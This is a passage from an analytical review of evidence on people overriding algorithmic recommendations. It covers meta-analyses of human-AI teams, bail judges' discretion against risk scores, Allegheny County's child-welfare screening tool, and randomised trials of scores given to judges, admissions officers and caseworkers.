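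The second comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. When a person and an AI system are about equally good, one will score higher by chance in any particular experiment, and the comparison always uses the higher score. This might explain part of a small negative average, but it hardly explains the pattern that appeared when the researchers separated the experiments by whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (*g* = 0.46), but fell short of the AI when the AI was better (*g* = −0.54).

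Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single study, which used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an AI system with the same accuracy:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging whether to trust themselves or the AI. The override condition from earlier applies to the hotel task, which is a yes-or-no question. Accuracy fell from 73% to 69%, so people who departed from the AI's answers were wrong more often than right. That isn't surprising, because participants working alone barely did better than chance.

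Because statistical rules do so well against experts, decisions in courts and lending will more often resemble the hotel task than the bird task, which is a reason for caution about free overrides. But over 95% of the systems in the review gave the final decision to the person, so the review contains little evidence about other ways of combining people and algorithms.

People and AI can instead each handle different parts of a task. Only three of the 106 experiments fixed such a division in advance. On average, the combination outperformed the better of the two working alone (*g* = 0.22), but the plausible range was −0.42 to 0.87, so the advantage could easily have been due to chance.

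### The 2026 update on generative AI

Most of the systems in the 2024 review were older kinds of AI. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the review for generative AI, which produces text or images, using data up to October 2026. The new collection has 1,955 effects from 420 papers, nearly all of them not in the earlier review. People with AI again did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.53. Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those experiments, people with AI again did worse than whichever was better, people alone or the AI alone, with a *g* of −0.35.

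That second result is less certain because it depends on just 54 experiments. Removing eight with unusual results reduced the gap to −0.20, though it remained statistically significant. The update also excluded simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so it contains no experiments on a points table like the one used in bail. Still, the update suggests that the pattern wasn't limited to one generation of technology.

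Relative ability mattered here too. AI raised people's performance much more when the AI alone was better than the people alone. Combinations in which people and AI divided the work also did better than other combinations, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the two. Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested many features without adjusting for the number of tests, so some apparent effects may be due to chance. Experiments that divided the work may also have differed from the rest in other ways.

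AI agents did nearly all the work of the update. They searched 15,495 records, kept 2,403 after reading the abstracts, chose 420 papers and extracted the numbers from them. The human researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. A second agent, built on another company's model, agreed with 90% of the sampled decisions about abstracts and 83% of those about full papers. It found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers.

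Finding no errors in 30 papers still leaves room for errors in up to about one paper in ten. Two AI models may also misread a paper in the same way, so their agreement doesn't prove that either is right. Smaller experiments reported larger benefits over people working alone, which can happen when disappointing small studies go unpublished, so the 0.53 may be somewhat too high. The best reason to trust the overall pattern is its similarity to the 2024 result, which human reviewers produced from different papers.

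### Showing people how sure the algorithm is

The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant effect from showing people how confident an algorithm is, which is meant to help them tell when it is wrong. It also found no significant effect from adding explanations, though the 2026 update found that explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone.

Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared several displays directly. In one experiment, 100 people tried to complete difficult visual patterns. The researchers chose ten puzzles for each person so that the AI was right about six and wrong about four. One group saw only the AI's answer. A second also saw the probability the AI gave to every possible answer, in effect a ranked list. A third saw a written explanation, a fourth saw a picture highlighting the parts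 of the puzzle that had influenced the AI, and a fifth had no help.

People without help solved 25% of the puzzles, while the groups with AI solved between 54% and 61%. The group that saw probabilities did best, but the differences among the four displays could easily be due to chance. People who saw probabilities corrected 38% of the AI's mistakes, compared with 16% for those who read explanations. That gap is large, but each group had only 20 people, and the differences in correction rates among the displays fell just short of statistical significance.

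The result was different for logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI was again right 60% of the time. People who saw only its answers were right 49% of the time, and those who saw probabilities 47%, so both groups would have done better by copying the AI. People who read the AI's written explanations were right 73% of the time. They accepted more of its correct answers and caught more of its mistakes than any other group. Explanations plausibly helped because people can check each step of a verbal argument, whereas a probability doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong. These participants still missed more than half of the AI's mistakes.

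An explanation can also raise confidence without improving judgement. In a separate experiment, 27 people answered visual puzzles three times: first alone, then after seeing the AI's answer, and then after seeing an explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when they saw the answer, and was 49% after the explanation. Their confidence barely changed when they saw the answer but rose after the explanation. Staff who are asked whether explanations are useful might therefore overrate them.

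Cohen and colleagues also tried using the AI's confidence to decide whose answer to use, much as in the referral rules described earlier. They accepted the AI's first choice when the gap between its two most probable answers was large enough, and otherwise kept the person's answer. When they applied this rule afterwards to the group that had seen probabilities, accuracy rose from 61% to 70%, mainly because the rule stopped people from rejecting correct answers. The rule still needs to be tested with new participants, since this analysis reused existing responses. It is also difficult to judge probability displays from these puzzles, because the researchers fixed the AI's accuracy by choosing which puzzles to include, and its stated probabilities may have been poorly calibrated for that selection.

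### Stakes, expertise and private information

Participants in these experiments usually risk a few dollars, and nobody goes to jail or loses a benefit because of a bad forecast. Higher stakes could make people more careful, but they could also make officials defer to the algorithm to avoid blame if a case goes wrong. Most of these studies paid participants for accuracy, which gives them no reason to worry about blame.

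Many of the participants were students or people who do small paid tasks online. Experts might make better overrides, but they might also be less willing to take good advice. Dietvorst and colleagues cite a 1986 study by Hal Arkes, Robyn Dawes and Caryn Christensen in which people who knew more about the subject relied less on a helpful rule and did worse as a result. The 2024 meta-analysis found no significant difference between types of participant. In the 2026 update, people recruited from online task sites gained less from AI than others did, so results from those sites may understate how much AI helps other users.

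The most important omission is private information. Researchers in the forecasting studies deliberately gave people and models the same facts, which allows a clean comparison but removes the best reason to overrule an algorithm. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that large adjustments can sometimes improve forecasts when the forecaster knows something important that the algorithm doesn't, and that a tight cap on adjustments may then be a mistake.

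People in laboratories may also intervene far more often than officials do. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a tool that Catalan prisons use to predict reoffending. Staff see its assessment before confirming or modifying it, and they agree with it 96.8% of the time. Sele and Chugunova's monitors left only 37% of recommendations unchanged. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since changing a forecast by two percentiles is a much smaller step than changing a prisoner's risk assessment. But if people intervene in most cases in an experiment, we may learn little from it about offices where staff almost never intervene.

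## Records of real overrides by judges, managers and caseworkers

Staff in the Catalan prisons almost always accept the software's assessment, but bail judges in one large American city departed from an algorithm's recommendation in 18% of cases. The judges were deciding about real defendants and had facts that the algorithm ignored, so their records cover much of what the laboratory experiments leave out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) used these records in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* to estimate whether the overrides made bail decisions better or worse.

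### Bail judges who could overrule freely

The study covers 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided between October 2016 and March 2020 in an unnamed mid-Atlantic city. The city's pretrial agency began supplying risk scores in the mid-2000s. In each case the judge received a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, much like those of the PSA. The algorithm recommended detention for anyone with a 6 for a new arrest, about 16% of defendants, and release for everyone else. Judges could overrule it for any reason, and did so in 54% of the cases where it recommended detention and 12% of those where it recommended release.

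The report also contained facts that the algorithm didn't use, such as the defendant's address, whether he had a telephone, and the details of the charge. A pretrial officer sometimes added a note about signs of mental illness or a threat to a victim. The hearing usually lasted less than five minutes, with the defendant attending by video, and judges generally made up their minds from the report beforehand. The researchers could therefore read most of what the judges had read.

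The judges also had an unusually clear legal aim. They were supposed to release most people while minimizing missed court dates and new arrests, and they could consider other facts only as evidence about those two risks.

### Comparing judge and algorithm at the same release rate

A judge may overrule an algorithm because she thinks it has misjudged a defendant, or because she prefers to jail fewer people in general. To separate skill from leniency, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of her defendants, they compared the share of those released who missed court or were arrested again with the share who would have done so among the 85% with the lowest risk scores.

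If the number of releases is fixed, a judge who overrides the algorithm to release someone with a high risk score must jail someone with a lower score instead. Under the override condition, these exchanges do good if the people she releases are less likely to fail than the people she jails in their place.

Selective labels make this hard to check, because some of the people with low scores were in jail. Like Kleinberg and colleagues, the researchers relied on the near-random assignment of cases, here among judges working similar shifts. For example, among defendants with the lowest 85% of scores, one judge might release 80%, of whom 13% fail, while another releases 90%, of whom 13.5% fail. A straight line through those two points reaches 14% at a release rate of 100%, which is the estimated failure rate if the whole group were released, as the algorithm would do. If a third judge releases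 85% of all her defendants and 16% of them fail, her failure rate is two percentage points higher than the algorithm's estimated rate. The researchers drew lines like this through the results of all 62 judges, for a range of score cut-offs.

Random assignment matters because, without it, the share of judges in the mid-Atlantic records who do worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0% to 98%. The range depends on what is assumed about the jailed defendants, from all of them behaving well if released to all of them failing.

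### How the judges did

On average, the judges' discretion raised the failure rate by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. In a caseload of 1,000 with 830 releases, that would mean about 20 more people missing court or being arrested again. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. Angelova and colleagues report the same two percentages in the 2025 version, published in the *Review of Economic Studies*. These are percentages of judges, not of overrides, so a judge in the 90% may have made many good overrides but even more bad ones.

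The researchers also estimate that 69% of judges did worse than a rule that released the same number of people at random. This estimate is much less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points compared with 6 for the 90% figure, so the true share could plausibly be as low as about 42%.

It also implies, oddly, that the defendants kept in jail would have failed less often than those released. About 15.9% of released defendants failed, but the researchers estimate that only 14.7% of all defendants would have failed if everyone had been released. For both figures to be right, the 17% who stayed in jail would have failed only about 9% of the time. An alternative estimate, from a line that can curve, is 13.5% for all defendants, which would mean an implausibly low failure rate of about 2% for those in jail.

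Cash bail may explain part of the pattern. Judges often set it, and the study counts defendants who didn't pay it as detained, so some were probably in jail because they were poor and not because they were especially risky.

The comparison with the algorithm depends less on extending a line beyond the data, because at the lower scores at least one judge usually released everybody. In one check, the researchers extended each line only as far as the most lenient judge and allowed for any outcome among the remaining defendants. At least 87% of judges still did worse than the algorithm.

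Differences between judges also persisted. After a correction for chance, the correlation between judges' results in the first and second halves of their cases was 0.64. But even with an average of about 600 cases per judge, the estimates were too imprecise to show reliably how well each judge did. A court that wanted to let only its best judges overrule the algorithm would have trouble identifying them.

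When the researchers weighted each kind of failure by its estimated cost to society, 91% of judges still did worse than the algorithm. The weighting allows for the possibility that judges were not simply aiming for the fewest failures, and might, for instance, have tolerated missed hearings in order to prevent violent crime. The less accurate judges also didn't seem to be giving up accuracy for racial fairness, which the researchers measured by comparing the release rates of white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way if released. About a third of judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm, and those who beat it on accuracy tended to beat it on fairness too.

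### What set the better judges apart

To find out why some judges did better, the researchers divided them into two groups. They put a judge in the better group if the estimated probability that she did worse than the algorithm was below 90%. This group is broader than the 10% who beat the algorithm, so it probably includes some judges who did worse. The researchers describe this part of their evidence as suggestive.

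Judges in the two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for people with similar scores. They also used the recorded facts in much the same way. For example, both groups were 13 to 15 percentage points less likely to release someone who was already on probation or parole than someone with the same score who was not. Years of experience, political party and a law degree made no clear difference to which group a judge was in. Only police work did, with former officers less likely to be in the better group.

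In a form of bootstrapping, the researchers then trained one model to copy the better judges and another to copy the weaker ones, using only facts that the algorithm also had. The two models did almost equally well, and both did slightly worse than the algorithm. Such models can outperform the experts they copy by removing inconsistency, but here only the weaker judges did worse than their model. The better judges outperformed theirs, so their departures from their own habits contained useful information.

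The reports give some idea of what that information was. The weaker judges were less willing to release people who had no telephone or lived in another state, although neither fact was a good predictor of risk. They were more willing than the better judges to release people whom a pretrial officer had flagged for an aggravating factor, although these flags predicted failure. In a survey of 28 judges, the better ones said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and defendants' finances, and less to race. The sample is small, and judges may not describe their own reasoning accurately, but their answers are consistent with the court records.

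Weaker judges also seem to have let unrelated cases influence their decisions. Occasionally a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a very serious violent crime while on pretrial release. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed. Release rates then returned to normal. Among all judges, the drop was 10 points for non-white defendants and less than one point for white defendants. The failure rate among those released didn't noticeably improve, though the estimate is imprecise.

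The groups also set different conditions for release. Weaker judges were about 10 percentage points more likely to set cash bail, which the algorithm never recommended. Better judges ordered supervision and drug or alcohol conditions more often. This complicates the comparison, because those conditions may prevent failures, and some judges may have beaten the algorithm partly by changing what people did after release as well as predicting it.

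### Managers who hire against a test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that began testing applicants for low-skilled service jobs but let managers overrule the test. Workers hired with the test stayed about 15% longer than those hired without it. But when applicant pools were similar, the more often managers appeared to overrule the test, the sooner their hires left.

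A manager might knowingly hire people who will leave sooner but do better work. The researchers had data on output per hour for some of the firms, and they concluded that this trade-off was unlikely to explain the result. They inferred that managers make exceptions both when they know something useful and when they are biased or mistaken.

A claim about the typical manager who makes many exceptions to a hiring test leaves open whether a few exceptions would help. Suppose one manager overrules the test twice a year, for two applicants she has worked with before, and another overrules it 20 times a year because he trusts his impressions in interviews. The second will probably hire worse people on average, but that doesn't mean the first should lose her two exceptions. Hiring records may also misclassify some decisions. If the applicant with the best score has taken another job by the time the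 firm calls, the manager who hires the next person may appear to have overruled the test.

In the bail study, by contrast, the number of overrides didn't distinguish the better judges from the weaker ones. An employer or court that monitors only how often people overrule an algorithm could therefore miss differences in how well they decide.

### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, provide the best-known evidence in favour of overrides. When someone calls the county's hotline about possible abuse or neglect, a worker decides whether to "screen in" the call, which means sending it for investigation. Since August 2016 most calls have come with a score from 1 to 20 from the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. The tool uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or be the subject of another call. If the predicted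 risk of removal is high enough, a "mandatory screen-in" label appears, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close the call without an investigation.

The county later discovered that a software fault had set some of the algorithm's inputs to zero, so workers had seen wrong scores for some families. The fault created something like an experiment, though one that would have been unethical to run deliberately. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that workers saw with recalculated ones.

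The workers clearly used the tool. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its launch, but the share rose from 58% to 71% for families whose correct score was high enough for the mandatory label. Yet they were less likely to follow the tool when it was wrong. They investigated 66% of all calls with the mandatory label, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake. Among calls with displayed scores between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher than the one displayed, compared with about 30% of the others.

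The investigations mostly supported their suspicions. Among the investigated families with scores in that range, the county accepted for services more than half of those whose scores were underestimated, compared with 15% of the others.

Workers were better at spotting scores that were too low than scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families whose same score was correct. When a mandatory label was wrong, they followed it more than half the time.

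This is good evidence that people can compensate for a broken algorithm, but it doesn't show that they improve on a working one. De-Arteaga and colleagues judge the workers mainly by how close they came to the correct score, and following that score would have brought them closer still. The workers may not have noticed the fault. A worker who relies on both the score and the family's file will tend to depart from the score more often when the two don't match, whether or not she suspects an error.

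### Racial gaps in Allegheny County

In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues compared the decisions of Allegheny's workers with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a high score. That rule would have produced a 20-percentage-point gap between the screen-in rates of Black and white children. The workers, who could see the score but depart from it, produced a gap of 9 points.

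The county then supplied corrected data, which removed many errors in how the records identified individual children. Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*, repeated the calculations:

| | Original data | Corrected data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Black–white gap, algorithm alone | 20 points | 17.9 points |
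| Black–white gap, workers with the score | 9 points | 7.1 points |
| Accuracy, algorithm alone | 51.0% | 48.4% |
| Accuracy, workers with the score | 46.5% | 50.4% |

The finding about race held, but the one about accuracy reversed. Stapleton and colleagues no longer say whether the workers or the algorithm were more accurate, which seems right when a change in the data can change the answer.

One weakness of the racial comparison is that the algorithm-only rule would have investigated more children than the workers did. On the corrected data, it would have screened in 58% of children, while the workers screened in about 47% of Black and white children combined. A stricter rule, investigating only children with the mandatory label (about 26% of the total), would have had a smaller gap of 11.7 points. At the workers' screen-in rate, the algorithm's gap would probably have been between 11.7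 and 17.9 points, still well above the workers' 7.1.

In a 2022 follow-up to the study of the software fault, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova found that introducing the tool did not affect disparities in the county. The gap in workers' decisions was similar before they saw any scores. But workers did prevent the larger gap that the algorithm would have produced by itself.

Whether a smaller gap is better also depends on how many children in each group need help, which the records don't measure directly. They show removals and repeated calls, which depend partly on who reports families and how the agency responds.

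### Bias, error or a different value

De-Arteaga and colleagues describe a 2019 study of bail decisions in Kentucky, Alex Albright's *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*. The gap between Black and white defendants grew after the state introduced risk scores, partly because judges overruled the lenient default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black. Judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely, which also widened the gap.

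Judges who overrode the score more harshly for Black defendants might have known something about them that the score left out, so a difference in override rates doesn't by itself prove that the additional harsh overrides were mistakes. Researchers would need to check whether those defendants were riskier than white defendants with the same score. The mid-Atlantic results give some reason to suspect mistakes, because judges there became harsher towards non-white defendants after an unrelated crime, and useful private information is very unlikely to explain that reaction.

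The evidence from Virginia is harder to interpret. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac found that judges who received risk scores at sentencing were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores. Angelova and colleagues point out that sentencing judges, unlike bail judges, may pursue several aims at once. This leniency would look like a serious error if the only aim were to prevent reoffending, but a judge may accept that a 19-year-old is likely to reoffend and still think him less to blame than a man of 40, or more likely to suffer lasting harm in prison.

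The earlier threshold calculation shows how such a value can look like a mistake. If needless imprisonment and needless leniency are equally bad, a judge should imprison anyone with a risk above 50%. If she thinks needless imprisonment is twice as bad for the young, her threshold for them rises to about 67%. She would then spare a 19-year-old with a 60% risk and imprison a 40-year-old with a 55% risk, even if she estimated both risks correctly.

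This leniency would be an error if judges underestimated how often young people reoffend. To check this, judges could write down their estimate of each defendant's risk before choosing a sentence. If their estimates for young defendants were accurate and their sentences were still lenient, the disagreement would be about values. Even then, the leniency might increase crime, and a judge who favours it should be willing to say how much more crime would be acceptable. Without such estimates, it seems fairer to treat the Virginia judges as having a different aim than to count every lenient sentence as a failed prediction.

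### Why the results differ

Much of the difference between the studies comes from what they compare. The bail judges had to beat an algorithm that was working properly at the task it was built for, which was also the judges' whole legal duty. The hotline workers had to notice when a score was wrong. Their job was also broader than prediction, because a decision to investigate depends on what the caller says, how many investigations the agency can handle, and the chance that a child will later be removed. Stapleton and colleagues compare evaluating workers on the tool's prediction task to judging players at a game they aren't playing.

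Access to other records seems to matter a lot. Allegheny's workers could look up a family's history in the county database, including the correct values for data that the fault had turned to zero, and they had also heard about the call. The bail judges mostly had one report and a short video hearing. But the better and weaker judges read the same kind of report, so extra facts help only if people know which ones matter.

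Training may explain part of this. The hotline workers in the study had learned to read case files before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people who start work afterwards will acquire the same skill. If they don't, a study from a tool's first years may make human review look more reliable than it will be ten years later. The tool also showed only a score, with no explanation. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that showing the underlying facts could have helped workers notice the fault or persuaded them not to look at the original records.

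Judges rarely get useful feedback. When a released defendant is arrested again, the new case generally goes to a different judge, and nobody can learn how a jailed defendant would have behaved. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about released defendants who failed, including facts about them that the algorithm ignored. The feedback would also need to include defendants who succeeded. A judge who hears only about failures might conclude that homeless defendants are dangerous, without learning that most of the homeless defendants she released came back to court.

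Incentives can also affect whether people follow an algorithm without making them better at spotting its errors. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain as the vote approached. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and defendants' misconduct changed little. In a later study of bail, Albright found that lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. McKay's account of the Kentucky research, *Who decides?* (2025), explains that adding recommendations changed judges' decisions even when the predictions stayed the same. Because the judges gained no new information about risk, Albright suggests that a recommendation protects them from blame if a lenient decision turns out badly.

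### Overrides without recorded reasons

None of these records contains the official's actual reasoning for each decision. Researchers count an override whenever the decision and the recommendation differ, but the official may have found a decisive fact, disliked the policy or never looked at the score. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues obtained transcripts of caseworkers' discussions for *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (2026) and found that the caseworkers disregarded mid-range scores. In such cases, any match or mismatch between the decision and the score would be a coincidence.

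Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from their review that evidence is still limited on when judges' overrides improve decisions. The mid-Atlantic study estimates that 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but it doesn't show which individual overrides were right. Written reasons would let a court compare, for example, overrides for mental illness with overrides for a missing telephone number.

Existing records also can't show how an office would perform under rules it has never tried. If the city had denied its judges any discretion, they might have read the reports less carefully or pressed the agency to change the algorithm. If Allegheny had required a supervisor's approval for every override, workers might have objected only to the clearest errors, or stopped objecting. It is also hard to isolate the effect of introducing a score by comparing the years before and after, because staff, budgets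 and the families who come to an agency's attention may change at the same time. Researchers can avoid that last problem by showing officials the score in a randomly chosen set of cases and withholding it in the rest.

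## Randomised trials of scores given to officials

When officials see scores only in randomly chosen cases, those cases should be like the rest on average in every other way, including facts nobody recorded. If results in the two groups differ by more than chance would explain, the score caused the difference. Ordinary records can't show the score's effect, because a judge who agrees with a recommendation might have made the same decision without it.

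### The bail trial in Dane County

From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, courts in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the PSA, the points table that New Jersey's judges use. Soon after an arrest, a Dane County judge chooses between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to return to court. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) describes how a clerk numbered the cases in order of arrival. Court staff gave the judge a printout with the PSA scores, a recommendation and the criminal history behind them only if the case number was even. In all cases, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and the lawyers sometimes added facts about the defendant's job, family or record.

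The interim analysis covers 1,891 people from the first year. The judge chose a signature bond for 705 of the 943 people whose scores were hidden and 705 of the 948 whose scores were shown. Overall, showing the scores made decisions neither harsher nor more lenient.

The equal totals conceal some changes in who got which decision. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, compared each decision with the PSA's recommendation, using a slightly updated version of the same data. These percentages follow from their counts:

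| | Score hidden | Score shown |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Cash bail set when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Cash bail set when the PSA recommended a signature bond | 14.9% | 11.4% |

Showing the judge the recommendation raised agreement with it by only about 5.6 percentage points, from 70% to roughly three-quarters of cases. Someone who had only the records in the right-hand column might conclude that the recommendation was very influential, because they would not know how often the judge agreed with it without seeing it.

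Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024), in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*, report the final results of the whole trial, including a two-year follow-up. Decisions again moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among people who scored 5 out of 6 for new criminal activity, 45% received a signature bond when the score was available and 58% when it wasn't. But there were no statistically significant differences in new criminal activity (28% of people whose scores were available and 27% of the others), missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or racial fairness.

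Griffin and colleagues offer two explanations as their best guesses. One is that the PSA didn't separate high-risk from low-risk people well in Dane County, where people with high scores for missing court missed it only modestly more often than people with low scores. Pretrial tools in general are only moderately good at this. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a review of six such tools, including the PSA, with AUC values between 0.64 and 0.73. The AUC is the chance that a tool gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the outcome it predicts than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

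The other explanation is that bail itself hardly affected behaviour. Griffin and colleagues estimate that only about 5% of the people arrested, or about 50 in 1,000 cases, would misbehave after one bail decision but not after a stricter one. A score that led judges to set bail for ten more of those 50 would have lowered the failure rate by only one percentage point. If this explanation is right, even a much better algorithm or much better overrides would have done little to lower the failure rate.

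### The recommendation without the judge

Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked whether the score made the judge more accurate. Randomisation gets around the problem of selective labels because both groups should contain about the same share of people who would behave if they received a signature bond.

Suppose that share is 700 out of 1,000, and the judge gives signature bonds to 560 of those 700 without the score and to 580 with it. She then sets needless bail for 140 people without the score and 120 with it. In practice nobody knows the figure of 700, but it cancels out when the two groups are compared. The researchers can count the people who received signature bonds and behaved, and a rise of 20 in that count means 20 fewer cases of needless bail. They can likewise compare wrongly lenient decisions by counting the people who received signature bonds and then failed.

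With this method, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no statistically significant change in the judge's error rate. The judge also didn't become clearly better at choosing which recommendations to overrule.

They then estimated how the PSA's recommendations would have done without a judge. This is harder because the trial had no group in which the recommendation was automatically followed. Among the people whose scores were hidden, the judge gave signature bonds to 195 for whom the PSA recommended cash bail, so the researchers know how those people behaved. But the judge also set cash bail for 89 people for whom the PSA recommended a signature bond, and the researchers can't know how they would have behaved under one. They therefore calculated a range of results that covers every way those 89 people might have behaved.

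Even with this allowance, the recommendations alone would have led to clearly more needless bail than the judge's decisions. The recommendations also had a higher overall error rate when the outcome was violent crime. The number of wrongly lenient decisions generally did not differ significantly between the two.

This seems to contradict the mid-Atlantic bail records, in which an estimated 90% of judges did worse than an algorithm. The difference may partly be because Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, whereas Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated Dane County's recommendations without adjusting them. The PSA recommended cash bail for about 36% of people, while the judge working without it set cash bail for about 25%. The recommendations may have done badly because local officials had set strict cut-offs, even if the scores ranked people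 fairly well. With more lenient cut-offs, the same scores might have matched the judge.

The preference for the judge also depends on how much weight each mistake is given. For missed court dates, the judge was clearly better than the recommendations alone only if one case of needless bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as one missed court date after a signature bond. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below these thresholds, neither was clearly better at any value the researchers tried.

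Ben-Michael and colleagues also looked for the best rule for when to show the judge a recommendation. In these data, the best rule was to show it only for people with fairly high scores and a violence flag, but this would have lowered the error rate by just one percentage point compared with never showing it. They present all these results as an illustration of their method, because the interim data cover only about 40% of the trial's cases.

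The Dane County trial is one of a series. *Triage Score* (2026) describes another in four Utah counties, where judges make the first decision about release from paper files, without a hearing. The paper uses those same files, which researchers obtained from the courts, so much less of what influences a judge's decision is hidden from the researchers.

### Two scores for the same college applicant

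*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) reports a trial that Lee, Alvero and colleagues ran at a highly selective American university during the 2022 admissions cycle. Every application had a score, and the trial randomised which of two scores the admissions officers saw, whereas the Dane County trial randomised whether the judge saw a score at all. Applicants no longer had to submit standardised test results, and the admissions office wanted another signal to help officers decide which of a growing number of files to read first.

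The researchers trained two models to predict who the university would admit, one on a single year of past applications and decisions and the other on two years. The models were about equally accurate. Each ranked the 19,545 applicants and scored them from 1 to 10 according to their tenth of the ranking. The models gave different scores to 73.2% of applicants, and those scores differed by about two points on average.

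This is an example of predictive multiplicity, and it solved an ethical problem. Researchers could hardly justify deliberately giving some applicants a bad score, but neither of these models was known to be worse. For each application, a random draw determined which model's score the officers saw.

The models disagreed about 14,305 applicants. The university admitted about 4.4% of them when officers saw the higher score and about 4.0% when they saw the lower one. The estimated effect of showing the higher score was 0.42 percentage points, with a standard error of 0.33, so it could easily be due to chance.

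Lee and colleagues say that their data rule out effects larger than roughly one percentage point. Only 4% of applicants get in, though, so an effect of that size would mean that the luckier draw raised an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The trial therefore shows that the score didn't decide who got in, but it can't exclude a modest influence.

If officers had relied on the scores, a larger gap between the two models' scores should have made a larger difference, but it didn't do so consistently. When the first model's score was three tenths higher, showing it appeared to raise the chance of admission by 3.7 percentage points, but when the gap was four tenths, showing it appeared to lower the chance by 2.8 points. When the second model's score was four tenths higher, showing it appeared to raise the chance by 3.7 points, but when the gap was five tenths, showing it appeared to lower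 the chance by 4.7 points. These reversals look more like random variation than the result of officers using the scores.

The result has two possible explanations, and Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell them apart. Officers may have taken the scores seriously but treated a difference of a tenth or two as unimportant compared with the essays and recommendation letters. In that case, their judgement kept the arbitrary difference between the models from affecting their decisions. Or they may have made little use of the scores.

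Applicants with high scores were much more likely to get in, and Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the scores influenced the decisions. That inference seems weak because the models had learned to predict the university's own choices. Successful applicants would tend to have higher scores even if no officer had looked at the scores. A third group of applications without scores would have helped. If the university had admitted similar applicants from that group, that would have suggested that officers made little use of the scores.

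Neither explanation implies that the officers chose well. Lee and colleagues measured only whether decisions changed with the score, because universities have several aims in choosing students and there is no agreed list of who should have been admitted. Officers who ignored the scores and tossed coins would also have shown no effect. The trial is evidence against the specific worry that a developer's arbitrary choice of model decides who gets a place.

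### Child protection and college advising

Trials in child protection have found larger benefits. Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) randomised access to an algorithm among workers who decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. The trial had a sample of 4,681, and the workers used the algorithm in real time. Access to the algorithm reduced hospital admissions for child injuries by 29%. This main outcome came from hospital data rather than the agency's own files, which partly reflect whom the agency investigates. Disadvantaged groups benefited especially, and the agency investigated or monitored Black children less.

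A 29% fall in a fairly rare event can depend on a small number of children. If the groups were equal in size and 5% of cases would otherwise have led to an injury admission, the reduction would be about 34 cases. It would be worth repeating the trial elsewhere before relying on the exact percentage.

The benefit doesn't seem to have come from workers following the score. In early results from the trial, workers with the tool were less likely than the control group to investigate families with a high predicted risk, and more likely to investigate families with a low one. Grimon and Mills report that these workers became better at examining the complementary information the algorithm emphasised. The score may have covered the family's history, leaving workers more time to consider what the caller had said. If so, automatically investigating every high-scoring family would have lost some of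 the benefit.

The second child-protection trial took place in Northampton County, where supervisors decide which cases need closer scrutiny. In *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo studied 4,752 referrals over 14 months. Supervisors who saw a risk score beside the usual case records arranged more services and more foster-care placements for the children at highest predicted risk, but changed little for the others. Later reports of maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that the score widened racial gaps.

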